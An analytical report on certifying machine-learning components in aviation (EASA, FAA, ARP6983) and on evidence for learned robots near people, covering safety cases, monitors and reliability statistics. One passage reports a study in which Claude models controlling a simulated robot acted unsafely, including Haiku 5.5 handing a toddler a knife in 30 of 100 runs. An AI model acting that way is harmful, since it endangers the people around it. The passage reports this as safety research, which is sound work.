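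On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal AI rules, in response to the EU's AI Act. It sets general requirements that don't depend on the type of aircraft or service. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2, in which the system assists a person or acts under supervision. The proposal includes unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without being given the right answers, but leaves reinforcement learning for later.

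In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal deliberately limits how critical a learned system can be and doesn't permit learning during operation. Operators will have to monitor performance in service and keep records.

The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, EASA still hadn't responded to the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to connect the general requirements to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields.

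### The 2026 draft and reinforcement learning

EASA's draft third issue of the concept paper, which it opened for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so it wants developers to define where the system may work and keep the remaining uncertainty within limits. The evidence covers the training data, scenarios or stored knowledge behind the system's behaviour, and how the system performs in situations it hasn't met before.

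Scenarios matter for reinforcement learning because the policy usually learns from them in a simulator, without a fixed set of right answers. A developer who applied the same approach to a learned flight controller would presumably have to justify the reward and show that the training scenarios covered the declared conditions and that the simulator behaved enough like the aircraft.

For operations with no person on site, the draft describes two kinds of oversight. A remote supervisor can step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent automatic system can monitor it. The second option resembles runtime assurance and shares its weaknesses.

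The draft also proposes considering a system's *net safety benefit*. Regulators have traditionally assessed what happens when equipment fails, without giving credit for the accidents it might prevent. Under the proposal, a system that clearly makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though not for the most catastrophic failure conditions and not below a set minimum. This is reasonable, because a collision-avoidance system that works nine times out of ten can save lives if it doesn't create new dangers. But the developer has to demonstrate the benefit before the system is widely used, when there is little service experience to measure it with.

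One possible source of experience is *shadow operation*, in which a system runs during real flights without controlling anything. This works well for a landing aid, because engineers can compare the runway position it reports with the true one. It is less informative about a controller, because bad commands don't affect the aircraft's next state, so the test can't show whether the controller's errors would compound.

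### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began looking closely at machine learning in about 2022, met with industry, and published its roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The roadmap's first principle is to work within the existing safety system and add new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk functions and gain experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against treating AI as a person. The designer and developer remain responsible for meeting the requirements, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports.

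The FAA's roadmap starts with frozen models, which do not keep learning after deployment. Once the FAA has accepted one, monitoring it in service becomes part of the aircraft's ordinary safety programme, according to a passage of the roadmap that Unmanned Airspace quotes. The FAA is concerned that models that keep learning may adapt in ways that make them less safe than the version it assessed.

When a product raises a question that the rules don't answer, the FAA and the manufacturer record it in an *issue paper*, together with the method they agree on for showing compliance. This procedure, which is older than machine learning, lets the FAA consider one specific network, with known inputs and a known use, before it writes requirements for networks in general. But the next applicant may have a very different network and have to negotiate again.

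### Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser

The best-documented American case is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function is level D, the lowest level for functions that can affect safety, because the pilot decides whether to take the advice.

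Collins chose the function because it was simple. Kyle Ford of Collins told a panel that the aim was to test the certification route, not to offer something new, and that the work with the FAA took more than a year (Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*). Collins gave the FAA a paper that described the network's design, intended use and operating conditions; the source of the training data and how engineers trained the network; and test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's standards for types of aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax the requirements for the network's assurance level.

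The low level made agreement much easier. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found that a neural network could meet every DO-178C objective that applies at level D. Structural coverage isn't required until level C, where a typical network could satisfy it with a single test.

The task was also unusually easy to check. Because a conventional algorithm already existed, engineers could calculate the right answer for any combination of inputs and compare the network's output with it, whereas no algorithm can supply the right answer for every image a landing camera might capture. The risk was also low, since a poor altitude suggestion would mostly waste fuel. The agreement is good evidence that the FAA's existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but it gives little guidance on what evidence would be needed for a network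 that controls an aircraft.

The FAA has also worked with Daedalean to study a harder function, neural landing guidance as a backup for GPS on small aircraft. The joint project also assessed the W-shaped process. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that in flight tests the system recognised both runways it had been trained on and runways it hadn't. The research was meant to inform later policy and did not approve the system for use.

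### The joint standard

Aviation companies want one standard that both authorities accept, as they have for ordinary software. Otherwise, they may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same product. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, has been writing such a standard since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

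Its first issue covers models up to level C that developers train with supervision and then freeze. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. The committee's central concept is the *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more models and the processing of their input and output data. For a landing aid, this would include the software that crops and scales each camera image. Developers assure the constituent as one unit, since a perfect model can still give wrong answers if it receives an image at the wrong scale. Conventional standards still apply to the rest of the system.

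The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target. At the time of the presentation, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee has not agreed on an approach for levels A and B. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

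### Process evidence and product evidence

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates mainly on how developers make a model and too little on the model that goes into the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA would like applicants to set requirements for and then measure.

| Characteristic | What the applicant would show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the right answers in the data used to build the model |
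| Behaviour | What the model does inside its declared conditions and outside them |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use |
| Confidence | How good the output is, as a statistical estimate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

Two networks trained on the same data by the same procedure, but from different random starting weights, can behave differently in unusual conditions. Their development records would be almost identical, so only tests or analysis of the finished networks could show which is better. Also, nobody has established how much a given set of learning assurance activities lowers the failure rate in service.

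The committee replies that its approach already depends on performance. The whole system's requirements determine how accurate the model must be, and a model that doesn't meet its requirements doesn't qualify, however well its developers documented the training. Careful development is meant to reduce unintended behaviour that tests might miss. The FAA accepts similar reasoning for ordinary software.

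The test results also depend on the process. Suppose engineers record landing approaches at ten images a second and divide the images at random between training and testing. Almost every test image will then nearly match a training image taken a tenth of a second earlier or later, so the measured error will be very low. A reviewer can find the problem only by checking how the engineers divided the data, because there is no sign of it in the finished network.

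Whether product evidence can be enough depends on the assurance level. At level D, the worst failure is minor, and the FAA's limit for minor failures is about one in 1,000 hours. By the failure-free formula, 3,000 hours of representative testing could demonstrate that rate. Level C has a limit of one in 100,000 hours and would need 300,000 hours of testing, which is practical only with many copies of the system or a trustworthy simulator. Level B would need 30 million hours. The FAA's approach is therefore most convincing for the less critical functions it is considering now. More critical functions would need proofs, independent protection and evidence about the model's development, as well as measurements of the finished model.

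In practice, the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. EASA asks for performance on independent data and for generalisation bounds, both of which concern the finished model. It also prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software and to concentrate on the frozen model. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which requires examining how developers gathered the data. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues explored another option, called Overarching Properties, and applied it to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Under this approach, the developer argues that the specified behaviour is right, that the system does what the specification requires, and that anything else it does is acceptably safe. No specific development steps are compulsory, which gives developers more freedom, but reviewers need more expertise to judge each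 argument than to check a list of objectives.

### Pilots and manufacturers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to keep sole authority over decisions. It told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Taken literally, this position would exclude much of what EASA's Levels 2 and 3 are meant to allow. Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping their role, but they are right to warn that a system operating outside its declared conditions may give a made-up answer without alerting the crew.

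Manufacturers have an interest in easier approval. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, regulators should judge the whole system, not the model inside it, and shouldn't demand more of a learned system than of a conventional one with the same risk. The pilots also ask for equal standards, by which they mean that a learned system must be as open to inspection as any other. The manufacturers are right that the acceptable risk should be the same, but a network can't supply the traceability that supports confidence in ordinary software, so other evidence has to replace it.

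The engineers on Evans's panel were more specific about the difficulties. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, said that only three functions in its autonomous flight system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. He said it is hard but manageable to prove that the training data represent all the weather, lighting and geometry an aircraft will meet. Jon Damush of uAvionix described an earlier project that flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that detects other aircraft. Even an independent test of that size with no misses would show only that the system misses fewer than about one aircraft in 5,700.

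Durand also wants a way to improve a model periodically without recertifying it from the beginning. Neither authority has settled how to do this. Until one does, a manufacturer that finds a weakness in an approved network may have to either go through a slow, expensive update or leave the weakness in place.

### Approvals so far

In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of that year. EASA's summary of its AI work for a September 2026 conference lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product. In the United States, the Collins issue paper is an agreement on how to show compliance, but it does not approve equipment for a particular aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about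 how to certify such systems with confidence.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035, and expects to approve Level 3B systems, which nobody can override, in 2050. Such long forecasts are uncertain, and EASA has already drafted guidance for all of these levels. If the dates are roughly right, most learned components on European passenger flights over the next decade will be advisory systems like the one from Collins.

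## What has been shown for learned robots that work near people?

Aviation authorities want evidence about a learned component before it flies. Factories mostly rely instead on separate safety equipment to protect workers whatever the learned controller does. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but much less well for a robot that falls over when it loses power.

Published results for learned robots are mostly counts of completed tasks, such as boxes moved or dishes loaded. They show rapid progress, especially since the summer of 2026, but they are poor evidence about injuries.

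### Walking

Learned walking controllers are already in commercial use. Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and power plants. In a 2024 software release, the company added a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy chooses settings for a conventional predictive controller, which still moves the legs. Boston Dynamics tested the policy in simulation and on its own robots before releasing it to customers.

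To judge how reliable a learned walking controller is, an outsider would need to know how many hours the robot walked, on what kinds of ground, and how many times it fell, even after a good demonstration. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich described an hour-long hike in the Alps by ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a learned controller. Even an hour without a fall would show, by the failure-free formula and at 95% confidence, only that a robot falls less than once every 20 minutes on average on such ground.

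Longer tests are feasible. To show that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, a company needs 3,000 hours without a fall. Twenty robots walking day and night would complete that in about six days. Falls onto a person are much harder to measure, because they are rarer and depend on where people stand.

### A blind test of manipulation

A robot's success at handling an object can depend on small details, such as a cup's exact starting position. An experimenter who knows which policy is running might place the cup a little more favourably or score a doubtful result generously.

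In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to avoid this. The team studied whether *large behaviour models*, policies that learn many tasks from demonstrations, do better than policies trained from scratch on a single task. They trained the models on about 1,700 hours of recordings.

The researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, they ran 200 for each combination. The real trials were blind and in random order, with carefully controlled starting positions. People recorded success or failure and filled in a checklist of intermediate steps, and the team checked how reliable the checklists were.

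Policies trained broadly and then fine-tuned on a task did better overall than policies trained only on that task. On tasks already in the broad training data, they were significantly better in 2 of 3 real tasks under normal conditions and 2 of 5 under changed ones. In simulation, they were significantly better in 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and 10 of 16 under changed ones. Broad training therefore seems to help most under distribution shift, although most success rates still fell when conditions changed. It also let the policies learn new tasks from fewer demonstrations. Without fine-tuning, though, the broadly trained policies were no better overall than the single-task ones, and sometimes worse.

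These results compare methods and don't measure how reliable a robot would be at work. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see. Even so, with 50 trials, each success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 10, so a gap of less than 20 points could easily be due to chance. The study's intervals also leave out chance effects in training, so a second policy trained the same way might do better or worse.

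In one simulated task, a policy with both kinds of training turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of runs. In 89 of the 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position, though it didn't freeze like this when the team changed the conditions. After the tests, the researchers also found that they had scaled the training data incorrectly. Researchers running a smaller or less careful study could easily have missed such problems.

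### Humanoids at Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and put them in the right containers. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time in what the companies call a proof of concept.

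DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of trials matters a lot, as the table shows with three made-up tests that each have a 96% success rate.

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 86.3–99.5% |
| 500 | 480 | 93.9–97.5% |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 95.4–96.5% |

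Even a robot that succeeds in 50 out of 50 trials could still fail almost one time in 17. By the failure-free formula, that result shows at 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 94%.

Five thousand picks from the same bins under the same lights would not be fully independent, so the last interval is too narrow for such a test. The success rate also depends on what counts as one trial. If the 96% refers to single brackets and the failures are independent, the robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time.

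A success rate for one task is a poor guide to others. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded in 93% of attempts to close a toolbox lid, 75% of attempts to take down a hanging mug and put it on a table, and 52% of attempts to sweep rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. Success rates can differ greatly even between a task and its reverse. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version, using five-fingered hands, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. With two-fingered grippers, that version's success rates on three other kinds of task ranged from 74% to 90%.

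### Language models in a simulated humanoid

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten test episodes, each with a new room, lighting and layout.

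GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra had perfect scores for playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes on the other six tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

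Learning from five practice episodes is impressively data-efficient, but ten test episodes are very few. If a model succeeds in all ten, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 74%.

The models may do much better soon. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second in its index, ahead of every design built specifically for robots. However, a robot can meet the 80% threshold and still fail one time in five.

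Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a previously trained controller. In the second arrangement, the safety of the robot's movements depends on both the model's instructions and the controller that carries them out.

### Why task success doesn't measure danger

Task success rates don't measure safety. A robot that places a bracket in the correct bin passes the test even if it hits a worker's hand on the way, and one that harmlessly drops the bracket into the wrong bin fails. Success rates can even improve while the danger increases. An arm that moves 25% faster gets more done, but it also has 56% more kinetic energy when it hits someone.

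Suppose two robots each make 120 picks an hour and succeed at 96% of them, so each fails about five times an hour. If one in 1,000 of the first robot's failures injures someone, it causes an injury about every 208 hours. If one in 10 million of the second robot's failures does, it causes an injury about every 2 million hours. Performance level d, a common requirement for machine safety functions, has a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. The second robot would meet that limit, while the first would exceed it by a factor of 4,800. A test of 5,000 picks probably wouldn't reveal the difference, since even the first robot would have an 82% chance of finishing without injuring anyone.

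In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models for dangerous behaviour in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A test that counted only whether the robot delivered an object could have scored those 30 runs as successes. The results show that safe answers in a text test are weak evidence of safe actions by a robot. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so 30% isn't an estimate for real homes.

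DeepMind also tests whether its models resist deliberate misuse. It has published several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model DeepMind also uses in its robotics work, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. Those results don't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. They also don't cover accidents that follow from innocent requests.

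### How factories use learned robots now

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and a new edition came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The new edition refers to collaborative *applications*, not collaborative robots, because whether people can safely work near an arm depends on what the arm is doing and holding. An arm may be safe next to a worker when fitted with a soft gripper, but not when fitted with a blade.

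Under this approach, engineers add safety functions, developed to a required performance level, that limit the arm's speed, position and force or stop it when somebody comes too close. These functions run separately from the learned policy and override it, so engineers don't have to show that the policy itself is safe. This is a form of runtime assurance in which the backup is very simple, because the arm only has to stop.

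One method is to keep the robot far enough from people that it can always stop in time. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + d_s + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the safety system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot takes to stop, d_s is the distance it moves while stopping, and C is a margin for sensor errors and an outstretched arm. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres, and the margin is 0.2 metres, then S is 1.3 metres. A laser scanner can enforce this distance without any information about the policy.

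Another method allows contact but limits how hard it can be. Engineers can treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, then

½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the highest permitted force, and μ is m_r·m_h/(m_r + m_h), where m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the person. Suppose the force on the chest must stay below 280 newtons and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 kilograms for the person, μ is 8 kilograms and the speed limit is 0.63 metres per second.

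Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models that are designed to stop when they detect a person in their operating area, but warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory could use the learned stop as an extra layer of protection but would still need a scanner or force limit that meets the standard.

Separate safety functions protect people well from an arm that moves too fast or comes too close. They are less useful when the danger comes from an object the robot is handling. The force calculation assumes blunt contact, but 280 newtons behind a knife edge would cause a severe wound. A speed limit also won't prevent a robot from pouring boiling water on someone or pushing a heavy box off a shelf.

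At a bracket-sorting station, engineers know what the robot will handle, so they can check the brackets for sharp edges, test what happens if one falls, and set the robot's limits accordingly. A general-purpose humanoid may pick up a different object for each instruction. Its safety case would have to cover every object within reach, or depend on the learned policy not to pick up a dangerous one or bring it to the wrong person.

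Some tasks, such as closing a stiff lid or tightening a screw, also require a robot to push hard in one direction while remaining gentle in the others. A single low force limit would prevent the robot from doing the job, and a high one would protect people less. Safety filters can restrict force by direction, but they need an accurate model of the contact, which is hard to get when the robot handles unfamiliar objects.

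### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

An industrial arm has a simple emergency stop: the safety system cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints in place. A standing humanoid, however, needs its motors to make constant small corrections to stay balanced. Without power, it will collapse if its joints go limp or topple over if brakes lock them.

For the second case, suppose the robot is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms and falls like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet. The fall releases about 580 joules, and the robot's head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second, which is 11 times the speed limit in the chest example. If the robot starts from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds, long enough for someone who hasn't noticed to walk nearly 2 metres towards it. A safety system that cut the power because a person was 1.3 metres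 away could therefore injure that person by making the robot fall on them.

The robot could instead stop walking and keep its balance, or lower itself to its knees before the power goes off. Either response needs the motors, battery, balance sensors and balance controller to keep working, although a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. The balance controller is then part of the safety system, so if it is learned, engineers cannot leave it out of the safety argument as they can with a policy for a fixed arm. To show by testing alone that it has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, they would need 3 million failure-free hours, or about 17 years for 20 robots running continuously.

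A simpler controller written by hand could take over and lower the robot to the floor. Engineers might be able to prove that this controller works when the robot is standing still on level ground. That would be much harder to prove when the robot is mid-step, on stairs or carrying a heavy box, which is when a fall is most likely.

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025. A practical precaution is to keep such robots away from people. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, which began commercial work in an American warehouse in 2024, moved containers in an area that workers stayed out of while it was running. If a fence keeps people farther away than the robot can fall, cutting the power is a safe way to stop it, even though it may fall over.

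Another solution is to mount the arms and torso on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but its emergency stop works on a level floor, and engineers can use a learned policy for its arms without also trusting a learned controller for its balance.

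## What would a sufficient body of evidence contain?

Tests, proofs and monitors each leave gaps when a learned controller has sole authority. Engineers try to close the gaps by combining all three in a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

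### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this vehicle has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours on these pavements". Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test log, a proof or an inspection to support it directly. They then argue that the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one. If all the tests took place on dry pavements, for example, they need a further claim, with its own evidence, that the vehicle is as safe on wet ones.

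Many engineers use Goal Structuring Notation to draw the case as a tree of boxes. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the notation can make gaps in the reasoning easier to see but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

A reason to doubt a safety case is called a *defeater*, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater suggests that a claim is false, as a video of the vehicle hitting a pedestrian would. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the discovery that testers cleaned the sensors every morning, which customers won't do. The safety team could answer that doubt by showing that dirt makes no difference or by adding a dirt detector. If it can do neither, it has to record the doubt openly as unresolved.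 *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and Waymo's approach

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case and lists many topics for developers to consider. According to UL Standards & Engagement, it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so developers must decide for themselves whether a system is safe enough. The scope clause, reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

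The standard also requires an independent assessor, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor may work for the developer and mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. The developer doesn't have to show the case to anyone else. A company could therefore conform to UL 4600 with a risk target that the public would reject, and the public might never see the target.

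*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York that covers only the learned component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers complete an argument template with their own evidence. In the second stage, they turn a requirement for the whole system into a measurable one. For example, "identify pedestrians near the crossing in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box the network draws around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The people who verify the model must work independently of those who trained it. The acceptable level of risk has to come from outside the method, as it does with UL 4600.

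*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence, to a learned component in a system that brakes for pedestrians. AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning and tries the extended method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones.

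In 1,000 random trials, the development team measured a success rate of 60.2%, a collision rate of 7.6% and an average of 15.9 steps in the zones. It then passed the vehicle to a verification team, whose test plan the developers hadn't seen. The plan included 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. In those trials, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23.5 steps, so Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle had to go back to an earlier stage.

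The separate team clearly helped, but the developers should have worried about the first result anyway. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it doesn't show that the true rate is at least 60%. The 20-step limit also applied to each mission, and many missions could have exceeded it even though the average was 16.

Waymo has publicly explained its approach in more detail than any other robotaxi company, though *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes its methods and not its results. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. The criteria include predicted crash rates compared with human drivers, stops in bad places, obedience to traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. For each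 criterion, Waymo has to argue in its safety case that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. Waymo doesn't combine the results into a single risk figure, which the 2025 paper calls "not currently achievable". A committee of senior leaders weighs the results and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

Outsiders know what Waymo measures but can't tell which results it would accept, because it doesn't publish the targets it sets before each review. The list of criteria isn't enough by itself, since it includes traffic rules and some of Waymo's cars still drove past stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent that. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry hasn't agreed on how to build the case for deployment.

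### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for this, particularly those written after the design is finished. She also argues that tree diagrams make the problem worse because they show claims as independent of one another.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo replied in 2023 with changes to the format of the safety case and to who writes it. Waymo's tables have one column for the limitations of each argument and another for the alternatives the writers rejected, with reasons. The writers are not the people who run the safety tests, and another reviewer inside the company checks for bias. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a documented search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and a *countercase*, which argues that the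 system is unsafe. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives reviewers a starting list of defeaters drawn from published cases, though its value to users is still untested.

These are sensible measures, but a countercase won't help much if its author's career depends on the launch. Outside review is better. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry best-practice guide and an international standard. Their review of how Waymo manages its safety case doesn't establish that the claims in it are true.

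Comparing a safety case's predictions with what happens later would be a more convincing check. Waymo already predicts crash rates for its releases. If it published those predictions before each release, outsiders could see how often they were right.

### A hypothetical delivery vehicle

Suppose a company wants to run small delivery vehicles on pavements at walking pace without attendants. A learned controller steers using a camera, and a separate monitor with a laser scanner brakes if the vehicle is about to hit someone or leave the pavement. The target is at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, where a dangerous failure means hitting a person or driving into the road.

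Testing the whole vehicle against that target would take 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. Twenty vehicles running ten hours a day would need 41 years. The company therefore tests the two parts separately and uses

dangerous failures per hour = controller failures per hour × share the monitor misses

It aims for a controller that fails at most 10⁻⁴ times per hour and a monitor that misses at most 1% of *demands*, the occasions on which it has to act. By the failure-free formula, showing the first takes about 30,000 hours without a controller failure, or five months for the 20 vehicles. An attendant walks beside each vehicle, and engineers count a controller failure whenever the monitor or the attendant prevents harm. Showing the second takes about 300 demands with no misses, which testers can create on a track by sending bad commands that steer the vehicle towards dummies. The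 product is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets the target.

This makes the road test 100 times shorter, but only by assuming that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed than at any other time. A *common-cause failure* breaks that assumption. Suppose 10% of the controller's failures come from a drop in battery voltage that also shuts down the scanner. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, so the rate is

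10⁻⁴ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is eleven times too high. A better scanner would hardly help, since the shared failures alone contribute 10⁻⁵. The track tests wouldn't reveal the problem either if the testers always started with a full battery.

Even without a common cause, the company can claim only about 90% confidence that both limits hold. A part that misses its limit can still pass its test up to 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one mistaken pass can be nearly 10%. To reach 95% confidence in both, the company could aim for 97.5% in each test, which takes about 37,000 hours and 370 demands.

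If the failures are independent, confidence that the vehicle meets the overall target is higher than confidence that both limits hold. A vehicle that missed the overall target would have at most a 1 in 400 chance of passing both original tests. But neither test checks whether the failures are independent. If engineers are 80% sure that they are, their confidence that both limits and independence hold could be as low as 70%.

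### Evidence of independence

Waiting for real failures to test the monitor would take as long as testing the whole vehicle. To show directly that the monitor misses at most 1% of the controller's real failures, engineers would need about 300 of them. At one failure every 10,000 hours, that would take 3 million hours.

The company can first design the monitor with its own battery, computer and type of sensor, and have a separate team write its software without the controller's training data. Engineers then list what the monitor and controller still share, such as the brakes, the weather and the bracket that holds both sensors. They can deliberately cause each shared problem, for instance by putting mud on both sensors or running the vehicle on ice, and see whether the monitor still stops the vehicle in time.

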